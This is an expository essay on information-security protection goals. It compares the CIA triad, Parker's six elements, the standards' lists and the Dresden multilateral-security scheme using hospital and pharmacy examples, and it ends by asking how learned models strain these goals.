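# Protection goals beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability, and their application to machine-learning systems

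## What a protection goal is

A protection goal (in German, *Schutzziel*) is a property that an information system must keep even under attack. The term comes from computer security, where most textbooks begin with confidentiality, integrity and availability, often called the CIA triad. Later writers, many of them German, added goals such as unlinkability and transparency.

Naming protection goals helps replace the unanswerable question "is the system secure?" with more specific questions that can be answered. The British health service ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it planned a nationwide computer network. Everyone agreed that electronic patient records had to be at least as safe as paper ones, but that settled very little. Ross Anderson (1996), whom the British Medical Association asked to write a security policy for clinical systems, blamed the confusion on a lack of clarity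 about the proper goals of protection. A hospital's patient records are the example here too.

### The classical three

Each of the three goals addresses a threat. *IT-Sicherheit* (Federrath and Pfitzmann, 2006) equates unauthorised gain of information with a loss of confidentiality, unauthorised change of information with a loss of integrity, and unauthorised impairment of function with a loss of availability. Franz and Köpsell's lecture slides, *Einführung in Datenschutz & Datensicherheit*, give a medical example of each: the computer's manufacturer obtains the case histories, someone alters the dosage instructions without anyone noticing, and the system is visibly down.

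Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information learn it. An intruder can break it without opening a file. For example, if he sees that staff in the cancer ward call up a certain patient's record every Tuesday, he can infer that the patient is probably being treated for cancer.

Integrity, in Franz and Köpsell's definition, means that information is correct, complete and up to date, or that it is recognisable when it is not. KASTEL (2013), a glossary from a security research centre in Karlsruhe, splits the goal in two along similar lines. A system has strong integrity if nobody can manipulate data without authorisation, and weak integrity if nobody can do so unnoticed. The glossary describes strong integrity as too strict to be practical for a complex system, and reserves it for small critical parts where a formal proof may be possible. The two texts also differ in that Franz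 and Köpsell's definition concerns whether the data are true, while KASTEL's concerns who changed them. If a nurse who is authorised to edit a record types 50 milligrams instead of 5 and does not notice, the error damages integrity under the first definition but not under the second.

Availability means that those entitled to information can reach it where and when they need it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer as ways to deny access. An outage of clinical records does harm even after it ends, because doctors will sensibly use a record less if it may not be there. Integrity also raises a legal concern, according to Ross Anderson (1996), because a doctor called to justify a treatment may find that the computer record does not count as evidence.

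The three goals also fail in different ways. Franz and Köpsell point out that a system's owner can prevent a leak but may never notice one, and cannot undo it. The owner cannot rule out changes and outages, but can detect and correct them. For example, a backup can restore the dosage instruction if someone checks it before the injection, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to an insurer.

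All three goals depend on the word "entitled", so somebody has to decide who may do what in which situation before the goals have a definite meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder call an act unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. This works well for a company's stock list, but it is less obvious who controls a patient's record.

### Goal, attacker model, mechanism

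A protection goal such as confidentiality states what must hold, and a mechanism such as encryption is a procedure for enforcing it. People often confuse the two by saying that a system is confidential "because it is encrypted". Whether a mechanism achieves its goal depends on the attacker model, which states what an attacker knows, can reach and can do. Federrath and Pfitzmann call a security function questionable or even worthless if nobody has stated how strong an attacker it is meant to withstand.

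The same protection goal can require different measures against different attackers. If only the treating doctor may read a psychiatric note, access rights in the database are enough against a curious clerk. They do not stop the system administrator, who can read every file, so the hospital has to encrypt the note and keep the key outside that file system. Encryption also fails against an attacker who built the doctor's computer, because he can read the note there before it is encrypted.

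The same is true of integrity. KASTEL's example is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which reveals an alteration on a single machine. If the file and fingerprint are sent together over a line that the attacker controls, the hash no longer protects the file, because the attacker can change the file and compute a matching fingerprint. A message authentication code prevents this by including a secret shared by sender and receiver in the calculation.

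No mechanism can protect against an all-powerful attacker, so an attacker model sets an upper limit on the attacker's strength. Franz and Köpsell describe that limit by the attacker's role (outsider, user, operator, maintenance staff, manufacturer), how much of the system he has spread to, whether he only watches or also interferes, and how much computing power, time and money he has. One attacker is stronger than another if he is stronger in at least one respect and weaker in none. This is only a partial order, because some attackers, such as a rich outsider and a poor administrator, cannot be compared. Showing that a hospital is protected against one of these two does not show that it is protected against the other.

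### Where the three came from

Computer security had a description of the attacker before it had a list of protection goals. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, partly to save money. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of the panel the Air Force commissioned. Until then the usual defence had been to clear every user for the most secret item on the machine, which removed the threat from inside "by definition". Once users with lower clearance could write programs on the same machine, the main concern was what the panel called the malicious user, someone already logged in. Commercial systems had no defence against such a user, because their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident. The military had hired teams to break into these systems, and every known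 attempt had succeeded. The panel saw little value in such tests anyway, because a failed attempt would have shown only that the state of the system was unknown.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the familiar division in a tutorial that became a standard reference. They name three violations (unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use) and leave the goals implicit. They attribute the division to earlier work, writing that security specialists had "found it useful" and citing a book chapter that Anderson published in 1973. They also explain why Anderson's panel was right about testing. Preventing *all* unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that every possible threat has been considered, and trying out sample cases gives almost no information about whether it does.

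Confidentiality, integrity and availability were named together by 1977. In *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security*, workshop results edited by Ruthberg and McKenzie (1977), one group of auditors defined computer security as protection against accidental and deliberate threats to all three. Federrath and Pfitzmann date the scheme to the early 1980s and cite a 1983 survey of network protocols by Voydock and Kent, so it evidently reached different communities at different times. Official standards and teaching then spread it further. According to *Security Design Principles*, on the Cryptosmith blog, most of the design rules in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial passed into the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of 1985, and a widely used textbook featured them in 1989. By the time Samonas and Coss (2014) reviewed the history in *The CIA Strikes Back*, practitioners treated the triad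 as their one point of reference.

Nobody in this history derived the three goals from a more basic principle. Franz and Köpsell state on their slide that the division is not a proper classification, but is sensible in practice. More goals can therefore be added.

### Following the arrows

To apply the goals, an analyst draws a diagram of the system. In a hospital, for example, a patient fills in a form at admission, and a clerk types it into the database. The doctor calls up the record from the database, and at the end of the stay the database sends the insurer a bill with diagnosis codes. Each step is an explicit data flow, a path from a source to a recipient that the analyst can draw as an arrow. The analyst asks the same questions about each one.

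| Arrow | Who may read it? | Who may change it? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form to database | The patient and the admissions clerk | The clerk, on the patient's word | Anyone able to cut off the admissions desk |
| Database to doctor | The treating doctor | Nobody on the way | Anyone able to crash or flood the database |
| Database to insurer | The insurer's claims staff, for billing codes only | Nobody after the hospital has signed the bill | Anyone able to interrupt the outside line |

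The first column of questions concerns confidentiality, the second integrity and the last availability. Each cell is a claim that someone can check, for instance by logging in as a clerk from another ward and requesting the record. The database represents the answers as an access matrix, a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the rights to read, write or execute in each cell.

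Checking the grid takes more than reading one cell. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" If O'Hara has no right to the file but may edit the grid, the answer is yes. If he may not edit the grid but may appoint the person who does, the answer may still be yes. This can get tedious, but the analyst always has a next thing to check. The method works because engineers build such systems from components that, in KASTEL's definition, offer and require functions only through explicit interfaces. Data should therefore leave a component only at known places, and if they leave anywhere else, the analyst has found a fault.

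The arrow to the insurer shows a limit of even this method, because the hospital's grid cannot control the codes once the insurer has them. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that kept some control over information after its release. It recorded the secrecy level of every input a program used and labelled the output with the highest of those levels.

### What a learned model changes

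Suppose the hospital wants a warning when a patient is likely to return within thirty days of discharge. No doctor can write down the rule, so the engineers fit a function to, say, 100,000 old records whose outcomes they know. These records are the training data. The function has adjustable numbers called parameters, perhaps several million of them. Given a new patient's record as input, it outputs a number such as 0.3, the estimated chance of a return. A learned model is a function like this one, whose parameters come from training on examples rather than from a programmer.

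In a common form of training, the parameters start at random values. The training program takes a record *x* with its known outcome *y*, computes the model's output, and measures the error *L*. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old; x, y)

Here θ is the whole list of parameters, ∇L gives the slope of the error for each of them, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step for each record (in practice usually for each small batch) and often goes through the whole collection several times. A single record can therefore shift every parameter, by an amount that depends on θ_old, which all the earlier records have shaped. Afterwards nobody can divide a parameter into shares contributed by individual patients.

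Suppose a hospital's "model" is a single number, the average length of stay. Nine patients have stayed six days on average. A tenth is discharged, and the average rises to eight. Anyone who knows both averages and the number of patients can work out that the tenth stayed 6 + 10 × (8 − 6) = 26 days, without opening the patient's record or having the right to read it. The hospital can use the same arithmetic to remove the tenth patient from the average exactly. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized the confidentiality problem in 1975. They mention systems that release the average of a file but withhold its entries, note that people might discern the entries through statistical tests, and leave the matter to other researchers. When a model has millions of interdependent parameters, neither a snooper nor the hospital can use this simple calculation, but that does not mean the record is safe.

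Much of the diagram still applies. Arrows still run from the database to the training program, from there to the finished model, and from the model to the doctor's screen, and the analyst can ask who may read, change or block each one. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, treats training data, inputs and the model as things to protect in this way. For example, only the right team should be able to replace the model in use. The chapter also lists attacks that these checks miss. Someone may infer confidential training data from the model's predictions, or may steer the model without access to it by supplying false examples, as when users of a photo site report harmless pictures as violent. The chapter concludes that some security requirements may not be realistic for a learned model.

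The missing part lies between one patient's old record and one prediction about someone else. Engineers can log every multiplication, but an analyst would have to draw an arrow from every training record to every prediction, and that diagram would not settle any question about access. ADEPT's rule doesn't help either. It would give each prediction the same secrecy level as the most sensitive record in the training data, so the hospital could show the doctor almost nothing.

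In a machine-learning system, confidentiality depends on what someone can work out about a record from the model's answers, as well as on who may read the record. Integrity likewise depends on whose examples led the model to answer as it did, as well as on who changed an entry. Goals beyond the classical three raise the same difficulty, for instance when a patient asks a hospital to correct or delete the data it holds about them. It remains to be settled which protection goals one can still state, and test against a specified attacker, when nobody can diagram how individual records affect the model's answers.

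## Parker's six elements and the dispute over how many goals there are

The best-known attempt to add to confidentiality, integrity and availability came from Donn Parker, a computer-crime researcher who had collected more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, Parker (1995) argued that these three goals leave out many losses that security specialists ought to prevent. He added possession, authenticity and utility, and some people call the resulting six the Parkerian hexad (CERIAS, 2021).

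For each element, Parker described a loss and went through all six elements to show that only that one covered it. Anyone who agrees that information security should prevent the loss has to accept the element. The argument fails if confidentiality, integrity or availability already covers the loss, which depends on how broadly one defines them.

### A stolen disk that nobody reads

Suppose a thief takes a laptop from a hospital office to sell it. He does not know it holds patient files, and the hospital has a backup. Parker would say that the hospital has lost only exclusive possession of the files, since nobody has read or changed them and the doctors can still use them. He discovered the element of possession while dealing with thefts of small computers, where the information was often worth more than the machine.

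A slightly wider definition of confidentiality covers the case. The overview standard *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27000) requires that information is "not made available or disclosed" to unauthorised people. The files are available to the thief as soon as he switches the laptop on. If the hospital had encrypted the disk, he could not read them, but the hospital would then have lost little besides the laptop.

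In Parker's main example, a gang steals a company's master files and all the backups and demands a ransom. Parker concedes that this delays availability until the company pays or recovers the files. The example therefore fails his own test, because possession is not the only element that covers the loss. SecAware's *The CIA triad revisited* (2019) illustrates possession with a policeman who seizes a computer to search it. Availability and confidentiality cover this case too, because the owner can no longer use the computer and the police may read what is on it.

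Software piracy is harder to reduce to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a customer buys one licence for a program and installs it on twenty computers. He was entitled to his copy, the vendor still has the original, and the program was never secret, but the vendor has lost control over its use. Parker thought security specialists had neglected such losses because governments dominated the field. A democratic government rarely sells information, so it mostly fears disclosure, whereas a business treats information as property. Parker regards piracy as a security problem even though copyright law covers it, because he counts that law among the controls that protect possession.

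### A forged record that nobody altered

Authenticity is the property that a message, file or instruction comes from the source it claims. Parker's example is a distributor who obtained the text of a book from an obscure publisher, changed the name on the disk to that of a well-known publisher and sold it abroad. Parker held that the book kept its integrity because it was complete and sound, but the example is awkward because the distributor did alter the name. A forged prescription is a clearer example. If a forger writes one in the name of a doctor who has never seen the patient, and the pharmacy receives exactly what the forger wrote, the prescription has kept its integrity even though it didn't come from that doctor.

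Whether integrity covers this forgery depends on what one is protecting. The prescription is intact, but if the forger entered it in the hospital's database, he changed the database without authorisation, which violates integrity as KASTEL defines it. Franz and Köpsell require information to be correct, so a false prescription lacks integrity under their definition even if it exists only on paper. US federal law defines integrity more broadly, explicitly including authenticity and non-repudiation (roughly, that people cannot later deny what they sent).

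Parker thought that stretching "integrity" in this way abused the word, but his own definition of authenticity is just as wide. He took it from a dictionary, and it includes "conformity to fact and reality". The nurse's mistyped dosage therefore lacks authenticity in Parker's sense, even though it came from her.

Even if one counts authenticity as part of integrity, naming it separately is still useful in practice. To detect an alteration, the pharmacy can compare the prescription with the original or with a fingerprint of it. That doesn't help against the forgery, because the forged prescription is itself the original, so the pharmacy has to find out who wrote it.

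### Data encrypted with a lost key

Parker argues for utility with the example of a company that encrypts its only copy of some valuable information and then accidentally erases the key. He describes the information as available but not useful, unless someone can break the encryption, and adds that its confidentiality has, if anything, improved. He anticipates the objection that the company has merely lost the availability of the key, and answers that the key is a different asset and the loss that matters concerns the information.

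This answer does not justify treating utility as a separate element, and utility is the weakest of Parker's three additions. ISO/IEC 27000 defines availability as being "accessible and usable on demand" by an authorised entity, and a file that nobody can decrypt is not usable. The dictionary definition of availability in Parker's own appendix also begins with "capable of use".

Parker himself partly agreed with his critics. He grouped the six elements into pairs (availability with utility, integrity with authenticity, confidentiality with possession) because the members of each pair share many controls. He also admitted one overlap, since anyone who breaches confidentiality always breaches exclusive possession too. Later users of the hexad have sometimes dropped this qualification. *Introduction to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2021 textbook excerpted on the Taylor & Francis website, describes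 the six as "nonoverlapping".

Parker's best remaining argument is the practical one that an analyst who has no word for a loss may forget the controls against it. For example, a hospital that takes "availability" to mean that the server is running may back up its encrypted files but not the key needed to decrypt them.

### The lists in the standards

Network engineers had already drawn up a different list. The international standard ISO 7498-2 of 1989 covers communication between computers. Its ITU counterpart, *Security architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT applications* (1991), is still in force and describes five security services: authentication, access control, confidentiality, integrity and non-repudiation. A follow-up standard from ITU (1994) lists the same five.

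The 1991 standard does not list availability as a separate service. Course notes from Rohini College of Engineering and Technology explain that the standard treats it as a property of the various services, and suggest that it deserves a service of its own. The omission is less strange given the standard's scope, which excludes measures inside end systems, installations and organisations. A hospital keeps its records available largely through such measures, including spare machines and a generator. Access control, which the standard does list, is more a means than a goal, since the hospital restricts who may open a record in order to keep it confidential and unaltered.

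Non-repudiation means that someone who sent or received a message cannot later credibly deny it. Unlike authenticity, it requires evidence that would convince a third party. If a doctor sends each prescription with a message authentication code, the pharmacy can be sure that it came from her, because nobody else knows their shared secret. But the pharmacy cannot prove this to a judge, because it could have computed the code itself. If the doctor instead uses a digital signature, which she computes with a key that only she holds and which anyone can check, the pharmacy has evidence to show in court.

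For years, ISO/IEC 27000 kept to the three classical goals but acknowledged others. Its 2018 edition defined information security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a note added that authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability "can also be involved". Accountability means being able to trace an action to whoever performed it, and reliability means that a system consistently behaves as intended. The note gave no criterion for when these properties matter and no reason for listing four. Other standards copied the note, and the glossary entry in *Information security*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), still quotes it from a railway standard.

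The committee has since removed the note. The final draft of March 2026 defines information security only by confidentiality, integrity and availability. The edition that ISO/IEC (2026) published in July has twelve definitions, the same number as the draft, according to ISO27001security's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*. DQS's *ISO/IEC 27000:2026 released*, a certification firm's summary, describes the new definition as broader, with more emphasis on authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation. The draft's definition does not support this description. According to the foreword, the document is no longer meant to be a collection of terms, and the committee did not rule that the four properties were superfluous.

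### Defining security without a list

The philosophers Lundgren and Möller argue in *Defining Information Security* (2017) that no list of goals, however long, can define security. They first turn the triad into a strict definition, under which information is secure if and only if all its parts retain confidentiality, integrity and availability. They then look for cases where information is secure without meeting this condition, and cases where it meets the condition but is not secure.

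Some of their examples are meant to show that information can be secure without having all three properties. A time-lock protects its contents by making them unavailable for a while. A poem made of fridge magnets that any visitor may rearrange has no integrity to protect, but nothing undesirable happens when someone changes it. If an employee sees a file shortly before she receives an authorisation she should already have had, she formally breaches confidentiality but arguably harms nobody's security.

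The time-lock and the poem are weaker counterexamples than they seem. ISO/IEC defines availability in terms of access by an *authorised* entity, so if nobody is authorised to open the safe before Monday, a lock that stays shut on Sunday does not violate availability. Lundgren and Möller accept the same reasoning for confidentiality when they say that a system with no secrets satisfies it automatically. The poem is a problem for ISO/IEC's definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness", but not for KASTEL's, because every visitor is authorised to move the magnets. The employee is a better example because it shows that people may be authorised who should not be.

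The same gap appears in their examples of insecure information that the triad counts as secure. They imagine that Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), was authorised to read every document he took. He has a traffic accident on his way to hand them over, and the NSA recovers them. No unauthorised person has seen the documents, yet it would be odd to say that the agency's security had held. In another example, a criminal takes a system administrator's children hostage, but the police stop him before he makes her do anything. For a while he could have done whatever he wanted with the system, although all three properties remained intact.

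In both cases, Lundgren and Möller argue, the triad confuses a breach with its consequences. They propose this definition instead:

*An object O is secure for a stakeholder H if, and only if, every agent A has just the appropriate access to every part P of O, relative to H.*

"Appropriate" means appropriate to the needs of H, so the same information can be secure for one party and insecure for another. Many Americans thought Snowden was the right person to have access, but the NSA did not. The definition also suits a patient's record, because the patient, the hospital and the insurer may each want different people to read it.

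The definition doesn't specify what access is appropriate, so one could object that it is empty. Lundgren and Möller accept that it is open-ended and see this as a strength. They compare security to moral rightness, which philosophers have also failed to define by listing properties such as kindness. Each organisation has to work out what access is appropriate, and Lundgren and Möller recommend the triad as a fallible rule of thumb for doing so.

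Their definition also fits forgery poorly. When someone forges a prescription on his own paper, the failure is that the pharmacy believes him, and he need not have had access to any of the doctor's records. Anyone may write to a pharmacy, so it seems strained to say that he had inappropriate access to its incoming post.

The Snowden and hostage cases refute only the view that information is secure as long as nobody has yet violated one of the three properties, and a protection goal requires more than that. If the agency's attacker model includes an authorised employee who turns against it, its files were not protected against him, whether or not the accident happened. Lundgren and Möller anticipate this objection and argue that the three properties cannot serve as goals either, because they are not necessary for security. That argument depends on examples like the time-lock and the poem,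 which are their weakest.

### Wider definitions or longer lists

Critics have also tried to add properties of people and organisations. In 2000, Gurpreet Dhillon and James Backhouse suggested supplementing the triad with responsibility, integrity (of staff), trust and ethicality. Lundgren and Möller object that a criminal gang could protect its information perfectly well through fear. More generally, adding conditions to a definition that is already too strict cannot repair it. Dhillon has continued to doubt the triad, and in his editorial *Redefining Information Systems Security* he locates security in an organisation's culture.

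Samonas and Coss defend the triad by interpreting confidentiality, integrity and availability more broadly. In their view, practitioners have not rejected the goals that scholars added, and the broader triad can accommodate those goals, so it will keep its major role in practice. Parker's elements partly support this, since utility fits easily under availability and most thefts fit under confidentiality or availability. But a broader goal is less specific. If "integrity" means that a prescription is unaltered, genuine and medically correct, the pharmacy needs three different checks, and someone who reads that "integrity is assured" cannot tell which of them anyone has carried out.

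Both strategies can be repeated indefinitely. Suppose a patient takes a perfect copy of a genuine prescription to a second pharmacy and collects the drug twice. The doctor wrote the text, nobody has altered it, everyone can read it, and it was never secret from either pharmacy. Someone following Parker's method might reasonably add a seventh element, perhaps "freshness". Someone who prefers a short list could just as reasonably widen authenticity to mean that the doctor is issuing this prescription *now*.

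Parker acknowledged that new technology or more inventive criminals might require further elements, although his later handbook chapter, *Toward a New Framework for Information Security*, still has six. His test can justify adding an element, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Showing completeness requires a rule for deriving the goals, such as one that combines a fixed set of things to protect with a fixed set of ways each can go wrong. Considering every combination makes the list complete relative to those sets, and critics can then dispute the choice of sets instead of proposing one more goal.

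## The Dresden scheme for protecting communication

Parker added elements one at a time, whenever he found a loss that the existing goals didn't cover. Around 2000, Andreas Pfitzmann, Gritta Wolf and Hannes Federrath, computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden, tried to organise the goals into a system. Their table covers communication over networks, with the things to protect along the top and the ways they can go wrong down the side. Federrath and Pfitzmann (2000) presented it in *Gliederung und Systematisierung von Schutzzielen in IT-Systemen* ("Structuring and systematising protection goals in IT systems"). Suppose a woman orders a cream for a skin disease from an online pharmacy and would rather nobody knew.

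### Contents and circumstances

The table's columns separate the content of a message from the circumstances of the communication. In the customer's order, the content is "one tube of cream", and the circumstances are who wrote to whom, when, from where and for how long. Encryption conceals only the content, so her internet provider can still see that she contacted a shop that sells only skin products.

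Pfitzmann (2006), in *Multilateral Security*, dates the concern with the circumstances of communication to around 1990, when storage became so cheap that anyone could keep all personal data forever. Federrath and Pfitzmann (2002), in *Technische Grundlagen*, a chapter in a handbook of data-protection law, note that by the late 1980s a single tape cassette could hold the personal data from West Germany's 1987 census. They argue that much personal data need not exist at all; a telephone company, for instance, does not have to learn whom it connects.

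The rows separate preventing what is unwanted from achieving what is wanted. Confidentiality is a matter of prevention, whereas integrity and availability mean that the system does what its users want. Pfitzmann's English version has three rows instead, one for each of the classical threats, and the two versions fit together:

| | Content | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the unwanted (unauthorised access to information) | Confidentiality, hiding | Anonymity, unobservability |
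| Achieve the wanted (despite unauthorised modification) | Integrity | Accountability |
| Achieve the wanted (despite unauthorised impairment of function) | Availability | Reachability, legal enforceability |

Samonas and Coss wanted to keep three broad goals, while Parker wanted to name more. The table is compatible with both approaches. Federrath and Pfitzmann explain that people had previously counted each new goal under one of the classical three. Anonymity, for example, is confidentiality about who is communicating.

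### The nine goals

In TU Dresden's *Exercise Slides*, confidentiality covers what the customer ordered, and hiding means that nobody but her and the pharmacy can discover that a confidential message exists. Encryption does not hide the message's existence, because an observer can recognise encrypted text. The customer would have to use steganography, which conceals a message inside something innocuous, such as a holiday photo. Pfitzmann attributes the interest in hiding to governments that tried to control cryptography and to music and film companies that wanted copy protection.

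Anonymity lets the customer use the shop without disclosing who she is, even to the pharmacy. Unobservability prevents people outside the communication from seeing her send or receive anything. The goals therefore concern different attackers. If she logs in under her own name over an unobservable connection, the pharmacy knows who she is, but her internet provider does not know that she is shopping. If she uses an invented name over an ordinary connection, the provider knows that she is shopping, but the pharmacy does not know who she is.

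Federrath (2006), in *Mehrseitige IT-Sicherheit und technischer Datenschutz*, describes the mix, which David Chaum proposed in 1981 to conceal who writes to whom. A mix is a relay computer that collects messages of equal length from many people and ignores repeats. It then re-encodes the messages so that nobody can recognise them, changes their order and sends them all out together. The messages pass through several mixes run by different operators, and the protection holds as long as at least one operator is honest. An observer may still notice that the customer is sending something, so her computer can also send meaningless messages, known as dummy traffic, to keep a real order from standing out. AN.ON, a German service built on mixes, had more than 10,000 users in 2006, but Federrath rated anonymity techniques very good in theory and only satisfactory in practice.

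Integrity covers both the order and the sender's name, if there is one. Accountability here is the same as non-repudiation in the network standards, so it is narrower than accountability in the old ISO/IEC note.

Availability has its usual meaning. Reachability means that others can or cannot contact the customer, depending on her wishes. She may want the pharmacy to warn her about a contaminated batch but not to send her advertisements. Pfitzmann traces this goal to mobile phones, which made it possible to reach people wherever they were and whatever they were doing. Legal enforceability means that a user can be made to meet legal obligations, such as paying for the cream, within a reasonable time.

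Pfitzmann puts legal enforceability in the availability row of the table, beside reachability, while Federrath puts it in the integrity row, beside accountability. Both choices are defensible. A court needs proof of the order before it can make the customer pay, which suggests integrity, but the pharmacy also needs a remedy that works when needed, which resembles availability.

### Multilateral security

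The pharmacy and its customer both want security, but partly against each other. According to Pfitzmann, in *Mehrseitige Sicherheit 2.0*, a talk in honour of the computer scientist Günter Müller, the public used to think of IT security as something for the system's operator and against the rest of the world. On that view the customer appears only as a possible attacker. Multilateral security means that everyone involved gets protection while trusting the others as little as possible. It has four conditions:

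- Each party has its own protection goals.
- Each party can state them.
- The parties recognise conflicts and negotiate compromises.
- Each party can enforce its goals within the agreed compromise.

*Technische Grundlagen* points out that without such a procedure, powerful parties often impose their interests on weaker ones. According to the chapter, multilateral security ensures that the parties know how far they can enforce their interests, but not that everyone's interests will be satisfied. Pfitzmann later added, in a version from November 2007, that any limits on what the parties can enforce must affect all of them equally.

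This condition is hard to meet, because a pharmacy can refuse to sell to anonymous customers and most customers can do little about it. According to the notes to Franz and Köpsell's lecture *Betriebssysteme und Sicherheit*, parties differ so much in power and money that technology can hardly make their interests in general count equally, though it may do better for security interests alone.

According to the notes, a party can also state its goals but may decide that doing so is not worth the effort, and conflicts over unstated goals then rightly fall outside the negotiation. This is reasonable if the customer knows what she is giving up, but much less so if she does not know that the pharmacy keeps a profile of her purchases. Federrath accordingly lists the user's understanding and a good interface as requirements. Wolf and Pfitzmann (2000) published *Properties of protection goals and their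 integration into a user interface* in the same year as the table. Six years later, Pfitzmann rated research on tools for stating and negotiating goals as good but listed no such product on the market.

The customer's bargaining position also depends on how many people have to cooperate. She can encrypt her hard disk alone, but she needs the pharmacy's help to encrypt an order. A legally binding signature requires a third party to certify which key belongs to whom. Anonymity requires many independent participants, because a mix that carries only one person's messages can't hide who sent them.

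### Buying the cream without a name

The customer wants to stay anonymous, to receive a flawless product and to hold the pharmacy to the order. The pharmacy wants to know who she is, to hold her to the order and to be sure of getting paid. Federrath and Pfitzmann list such conflicts between a customer and a merchant and suggest a technical solution for each. We can apply these solutions to the purchase step by step.

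1. *Browsing.* The customer reads about creams through a chain of mixes. The pharmacy may wish to know its visitors, but she does not owe it anything yet, so it has little reason to insist.
2. *Ordering.* Each side wants to hold the other to the order, so both sign it digitally. If the customer's certificate contained her name, her signature would identify her. She therefore signs under a pseudonym, and a trustee whom both sides accept knows the name behind it.
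3. *Paying.* She uses an anonymous payment system, which assures the pharmacy of its money without telling it who paid.
4. *Delivery.* The trustee checks the cream and the money before releasing either. He also has to forward the parcel, because a home address on the label would give her away.

The pseudonym resolves the main conflict through what Pfitzmann describes as a suitable combination of anonymity and accountability. The pharmacy can prove that the holder of the pseudonym placed the order. If she breaks the agreement, the trustee can reveal her name so that the pharmacy can enforce its claim.

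In return, the customer gives up her anonymity to the trustee, who knows both her name and her skin disease. If he sells his list or someone steals it, she loses the anonymity she wanted to protect. The compromise therefore protects her from a curious pharmacy but not from a dishonest trustee. Federrath and Pfitzmann acknowledge that both sides have to trust him, so the minimum trust required here is considerable.

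Customer profiles create another conflict. If a customer uses the same pseudonym for every order, the pharmacy can put together her medical history without knowing her name. Federrath proposes that the merchant commit to not doing so, using P3P, a standard format for privacy policies, but this only helps if the merchant keeps its commitment. A new pseudonym for each order would protect her better, but the pharmacist could then no longer warn her that two of her medicines should not be taken together. Linking her orders serves her own health as well as the pharmacy's business.

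### How the goals affect each other

Pfitzmann and Wolf also drew a diagram, which Federrath dates to 1999, of how the nine goals relate. An arrow from one goal to another means that the first implies, strengthens or weakens the second. TU Dresden's version includes an instruction to add the transitive closure, so if one goal implies a second and the second implies a third, the reader should also add an arrow from the first to the third.

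Such relations arise from the definitions. If outsiders cannot discover that a confidential message exists, they cannot read it either, so hiding implies confidentiality. The pharmacy cannot prove what the customer ordered if someone could have altered the order unnoticed, so accountability depends on integrity. Anonymity tends to weaken accountability, because the pharmacy cannot hold an unidentified customer to an order. A pseudonym reduces this conflict but does not remove it, as the trustee's role shows.

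The relation between anonymity and unobservability depends on the attacker. If the internet provider cannot see any message from the customer, it cannot tell that she sent one, so unobservability makes her anonymous to the provider, but not to the pharmacy. An arrow between two goals can therefore be misleading unless the attacker is also specified.

### How the goals change over time

Federrath also writes that confidentiality properties can only decrease over time, whereas integrity and accountability can only increase. He makes no such claim about availability, which can fall and rise again, as when a shop's website crashes and comes back.

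The rule for confidentiality is convincing because nobody can undo a leak. For the same reason, Pfitzmann thinks compensation can work for breaches of integrity or availability but not of confidentiality. Also, someone who does not know the customer's name today may work it out next year from more data.

The rule for integrity and accountability is plausible, but it holds only as long as the mechanisms behind the evidence remain sound. The pharmacy can later compare a doubtful order with the original or obtain a signed receipt it lacked before, and the customer cannot take back a signature the pharmacy already holds. But the evidence weakens if the customer's signing key leaks, because she can then blame a thief even for an order she really signed, unless someone recorded the time of the signature before the leak.

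A customer can start a purchase anonymously and identify herself later, but she cannot become anonymous for that purchase after giving her name. A cautious designer would therefore make anonymity the default and let the parties add accountability when they need it.

Pfitzmann also sees limits to what negotiation can achieve when people's interests change. Someone who did not mind sharing her diagnosis at twenty, for example, may mind very much at forty. She can renegotiate only about data that still exist, and only with parties who are still around and willing. Even if they agree, he thinks it hardly feasible to take data away from people who already have them. Agreeing from the start on how the protection should change over the years would be simpler, but the agreement would be just as hard to enforce.

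### Does the table derive the goals?

An analyst can use the Dresden table to find goals that are not listed in it. Parker's six elements did not cover the patient who takes a perfect copy of a prescription to a second pharmacy. The patient deceives that pharmacy about when the doctor issued the prescription. In the Dresden table, the time of a message is one of its circumstances, so the missing goal belongs in the same cell as accountability. The Dresden definition of accountability concerns only whether someone sent or received a message, but an analyst who checked every circumstance (who, when, where, with whom and for how long) would probably notice the gap.

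According to Pfitzmann, most of the goals arose from particular developments such as cheap storage, mobile phones and electronic commerce, and the table served "to impose some order" on them afterwards. The goals were therefore not derived from the table, and its rows and columns do not determine why one cell contains two goals and another only one. TU Dresden also defines unlinkability, meaning that an attacker cannot sufficiently distinguish whether two items are related, but does not place it in the table.

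Pfitzmann expected further goals, and in *Mehrseitige Sicherheit 2.0* he added two for online communities. Consistency means that a group of users receive the same thing at the same time, or can at least tell when they do not. Fairness means that they can use a service on equal terms. He left open whether these were new entries in the table or "meta" goals that extend nearly all the others. They are hard to classify because both concern relations within a group, while the original definitions mostly concern one sender and one recipient.

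A more serious limitation is that the table assumes messages, senders and recipients. TU Dresden defines confidentiality as keeping content from everybody "apart from the communicants". The pharmacy is a communicant, so it can use the order for advertising or combine it with other purchases without violating this goal. The table also omits software piracy, because the customer was entitled to receive the program. Protecting people from a legitimate recipient requires goals for what happens to data after they arrive.

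The same assumption causes problems if the pharmacy trains a model on past orders to predict what new customers will buy. The woman who bought the cream sent nothing to the person who reads a prediction, and the prediction is not her message. If the prediction reveals something about her, she has lost some confidentiality, but what leaked fits neither column.

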